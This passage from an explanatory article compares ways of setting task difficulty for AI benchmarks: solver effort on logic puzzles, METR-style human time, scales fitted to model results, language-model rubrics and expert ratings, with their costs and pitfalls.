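The comparison can't separate effort from size if the two rise together throughout the benchmark. A tester can avoid this by generating many puzzles of each size and keeping equal numbers from several ranges of effort. With three sizes, four ranges and 25 puzzles per combination, the benchmark would need 300 puzzles. Some combinations may be rare, since very small puzzles seldom take a solver many conflicts. *Beyond Accuracy* (Kaiser, Frigessi and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 AI models on CogniLoad, a benchmark with a similar design that independently varies a task's length, intrinsic difficulty and share of irrelevant statements.

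### The same slope for every AI model

A common difficulty scale also requires effort to affect difficulty about equally for all AI models. If a tenfold increase in effort adds one unit of difficulty for one AI model and three for another, the puzzles have no single set of b values.

If AI models share a slope, moving from an easy group of puzzles to a hard one should lower every model's log odds of success, ln(p/(1 − p)), by the same amount. The ZebraLogic results allow a rough check of this. The table compares the accuracies Lin and colleagues reported for puzzles with fewer than 10^3 possible grids and for those with 10^6 to 10^10.

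| AI model | Easier group | Harder group | Fall in log odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o1 | 97.2% | 78.0% | 2.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 98.4% | 73.5% | 3.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.7% | 4.0% | 4.9 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 81.3% | 1.5% | 5.7 |

The drops are roughly twice as large for the two AI models that don't write out long reasoning. The check is crude, since the groups are based on the number of possible grids rather than on conflicts, and 1.5% is only a handful of puzzles. But a difference this large suggests that reasoning models and other AI models need separate calibrations. In Verma's test on matched formulas, Llama 4 did better on the formulas that took more effort while the other two models did worse, so their calibrations would differ even in sign.

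The results for human time are more encouraging. METR compared about a dozen ways of fitting success curves by predicting results on task families left out of the fit. A logistic curve with one slope for all AI models predicted best. The slopes may still differ. METR's explanation is that, with about 230 tasks, the noise from estimating a separate slope for each model outweighs the benefit.

Careless mistakes can distort the slope as well. When METR changed Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the changed results were strictly better. The logistic curve predicts near-certain success on very easy tasks, so a few failures there make it shallower, which raises its predicted success on hard tasks. As one remedy, METR tried multiplying the predicted chance of success by 0.995, so that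 even a trivial task carries some risk of failure.

Lucky guesses cause the opposite problem on hard tasks. The usual correction adds a floor c to the formula:

p = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

If an AI model has to classify both formulas in a pair correctly and guesses at random, the floor c would be 0.25. A model that nearly always answers "satisfiable" has a different floor, so the tester should check for this bias first.

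Slopes can also differ between task families. The family term allows for graph colouring being harder than Sudoku at every level of effort. It doesn't allow for conflicts affecting difficulty in only one of the two families. The tester then needs two scales, and an AI model's ability on one can't be read as its ability on the other.

### New AI models and harder tasks

The most demanding test is also the closest to how a tester would use the scale. The tester fits β0 and β1 to older AI models and easier puzzles, estimates a new AI model's ability from the easier puzzles, and predicts its score on the harder ones. On the invented scale above, an AI model that solves 73% of puzzles with 10,000 conflicts has an ability of 3. It should solve 50% of puzzles with 100,000 conflicts and 27% of those with a million.

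If it solves only 20% at 100,000, the relation may have stopped being linear. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in advance to expect METR's nearly straight line to continue for tasks longer than those in the present set, and the same caution applies to conflicts. The AI model may also have run out of tokens. Kaiser and colleagues distinguish these two explanations by splitting accuracy into the share of answers an AI model finishes and the share of finished answers that are correct. If the model finishes fewer answers, the token limit needs to be higher, but if fewer of its finished answers are correct, the puzzles were harder than predicted.

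A scale with an uneven unit can still rank AI models well. When Nguyen and Fithian plotted their ability estimates without converting them to human time, the values matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly after rescaling (R² = 0.996), despite the flat stretch in the curve. So if conflicts turned out to be an uneven unit, the abilities fitted alongside them could still be sound. But the tester couldn't describe an AI model as able to handle "100,000-conflict puzzles" and expect the phrase to keep its meaning.

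### Which tasks have a solver

Testers can grade a task's difficulty by solver effort only if they can write the task in a formal language, a solver finishes on most instances, and a program can check the AI model's answer. Logic puzzles, timetables, scheduling and circuit verification usually meet all three conditions.

Planning problems, which ask for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal, often do too. A planner typically searches through possible states of the world, so the natural unit of effort is the number of states it examines. In Sokoban, which is a planning problem, the number of positions that can arise had no significant relation to how long people took. The experiments on AI models with formulas, house puzzles and counting problems don't show whether a planner's effort would be a better measure for AI models, so a tester would have to run all of the checks above from the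 start.

The scoring rule needs particular attention in planning because finding any valid plan can be much easier than finding the shortest one. For example, anyone can rearrange stacks of blocks without searching by first putting every block on the table and then building the new stacks, which takes at most two moves per block. Finding the shortest plan, however, is NP-hard. If the benchmark accepts any valid plan, a planner that looks for the shortest one may work for hours on a task that an AI model can pass with the simple method.

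Solver effort can measure difficulty for only some theorem-proving problems. For problems in a library such as TPTP, a tester can record how much searching an automated prover does, but provers often don't finish on the most interesting problems, so the tester gets only a lower bound on the effort required. Formalizing a theorem in Lean doesn't solve this, because a proof can be quick to check but very hard to find.

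Solver effort can't set difficulty levels for most software, research and knowledge tasks. A solver can compare two circuits because both have exact descriptions, but nobody has an exact description of what counts as a good fix for most software bugs. Answering a question about a historical date involves no search. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that one task in METR's November 2026 update was to design a new AI evaluation, and that METR's researchers scored the AI models' designs and found none useful. It is hard to imagine what a solver would count in such a task.

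This limited coverage affects what we can conclude from a high ability on the scale. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six AI models on work tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None met its standard for an employee, not even the two that lead Epoch's capability index, which draws on many benchmarks. A scale built only from puzzles would be even weaker evidence about such work.

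### When the AI model can call a solver

The large gains with tools in MathConstraint suggest that an AI model that can call a solver mainly has to write the encoding. If the model translates each clue correctly 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it will translate every clue correctly in 82% of puzzles with 20 clues and 67% of puzzles with 40. The formula for b should therefore use the number of clues, how many kinds of constraint they involve and how ambiguous their wording is, instead of the number of conflicts.

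Solver effort can still matter near the time limit, but the relevant effort is then the effort needed to solve the AI model's encoding, which may differ greatly from the tester's. For example, if the AI model adds symmetry-breaking clauses to a large pigeonhole problem, the solver finishes almost instantly. The tester's conflict count for the plain encoding would put the problem at the top of the scale, even though the real difficulty is spotting the symmetry.

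Some puzzles also make translation errors easy to catch. If a house puzzle is known to have exactly one solution and the solver finds two, the AI model has probably left out a clue or made one too weak. If the solver finds none, the model must have encoded at least one clue wrongly. It can then revise its encoding and try again. When a problem may or may not have a solution, the model can't catch errors this way, so the problem can be harder with tools even if it takes the solver just as long. A benchmark that allows tools therefore needs its own calibration, using only abilities measured with tools.

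### Human time

Human working time covers far more kinds of task than solver effort, and most people know what a two-hour task is. Its main drawback is still the cost. METR's latest results are in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). This update includes some tasks much longer than those in the earlier suite, but their human times are estimates, according to Newsroom America.

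Estimates of how long a task takes a human are noisy. From tasks with both an estimate and real timings, METR concluded that 80% of estimates fall within a factor of four of a task's true length, compared with a factor of about three for a single timed attempt. The noise causes the most error among the tasks that appear longest, because they are disproportionately those whose length someone overestimated. This probably makes the time horizons of the strongest AI models too high. A solver's effort can also vary severalfold with the seed, but another 20 runs take very little compute.

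ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* to see how much these uncertainties matter. If the human times were all too long or all too short by the typical difference between people, the time horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3. Accounting for failed human attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. However, their doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The trend is therefore much more reliable than the horizons themselves, unless METR's testers were systematically stronger on the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not check.

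How well human time predicts AI models' success also varies by domain. Nguyen and Fithian consider it a strong predictor on METR's software tasks overall, but cite studies that found only a weak relationship in video understanding and in a broad range of economically useful work. A tester who moves to a new domain has to repeat the checks for human time, just as with conflicts.

### Scales fitted to AI models' results

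Fitting difficulties to AI models' own results costs little if the results already exist, and it works for any task with a score. Ho and colleagues' scale can even be expressed in human time. They fitted the conversion

time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 · C − 4.58)

where C is an AI model's capability on their scale, and it matched METR's horizons well (R² = 0.85). GPT-4's capability of 1.60 gives about 4 minutes, and GPT-5's 2.65 gives about 3 hours.

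The values are circular, though, and they also change over time. Ho and colleagues' difficulties for the newest benchmarks will probably fall once more AI models do well on them. The scale rates whole benchmarks, not individual tasks, so it can't help a tester choose puzzles. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would also double its weight in the fit, even though the questions would be the same.

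Kaiser and colleagues define a task's "solver-derived workload" as the number of tokens written by a reference AI model that solved it, where possible the model that gets the most correct answers per token. The name could mislead someone looking for solver effort. The measure works well for comparing how wordy AI models are, but it depends on AI models' answers, and a single model supplied at least 90% of the values on three of their four benchmarks. For ZebraLogic, they also count the parts of the clues, which doesn't require any AI model's answers.

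### Rubrics

A rubric describes what each level of difficulty looks like. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) presents 18 rubrics, covering abilities such as logical reasoning, areas of knowledge, and features such as the volume of a task. The levels run from 0 to 5 and above. A question about where someone will look for a marble that was moved while they were away may be at level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

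A language model applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks, producing 289,944 ratings. Zhou and colleagues then used the ratings to predict which questions each of 15 AI models would get right. Their predictions were better than two kinds of method that learn directly from the text of the questions, particularly on tasks and benchmarks left out of the training. A scale based on solver effort would also have to predict models' results well, including on new tasks and benchmarks.

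The ratings don't depend on which AI models fail, so they avoid the main circularity of fitted scales. But a language model still produces them, as in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), which reuses the rubrics. If a tester evaluates a close relative of that model, the two may misunderstand the same questions. A newer model could also rate the same question differently, so the tester should record which model version produced the ratings.

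Rubrics and solver effort could complement each other, and the formula for b can include both. A language model would probably give two Sudokus with 25 given digits the same rating because they look much alike, even if a solver hits a hundred times as many conflicts on one of them. A conflict count, however, doesn't measure how confusingly a clue is worded.

### Expert ratings

Experts can rate almost any task, and the ratings stay the same once published. But experts may be rating how hard a task is for people rather than for AI models. Helzerman, Wilson and McLeman (2026), in *How Hard is Math?*, studied 360 problems from the Putnam, a very hard mathematics competition for undergraduates. The experts' difficulty levels correlated strongly (0.80) with how well human competitors did, but almost not at all with the accuracy of six AI models, which was about the same at all three levels.

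The result may not apply to today's best AI models, since the six tested were small or fairly old. All the problems were also at levels 7, 8 and 9 of the experts' ten-point scale, and a narrow range weakens correlations. The narrow range can't be the whole explanation, though, because the human scores cover the same three levels. On two benchmarks with a wider range of problems, Helzerman and colleagues found that AI models were less accurate at higher levels. Expert ratings may therefore be good enough to separate school problems from olympiad problems, but not to rank the olympiad problems.

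### Choosing between the scales

The table compares the five kinds of scale for a tester who is starting a new benchmark.

| Scale | Cost | Circularity | Coverage | Drift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Solver effort | Very low per task | None before calibration | Tasks with a formal description and a working solver | None if the solver is frozen |
| Human time | High, especially for long tasks | None | Most tasks people can finish | Depends on who is timed |
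| Fitted to AI models' results | Low if results exist | High | Any task with a score | Changes as AI models are added |
| Rubrics | Low | Some, through the annotator | Most tasks in text | Changes with the annotator |
| Expert ratings | Moderate | None | Almost any task | Little |

Calibrating solver effort takes away some of its independence from AI models' results, because β0 and β1 are estimated from those results. But the tester estimates only these two numbers, or a few more with size and family terms, while a fitted scale requires one for every task. Ten AI models and 300 puzzles may be enough for the estimates. The tester can then place thousands of new puzzles on the scale by running the solver alone. If the checks fail, the 300 puzzles still have difficulties fitted to the AI models' results, and the tester can use the solver just to check that new puzzles aren't all trivial.
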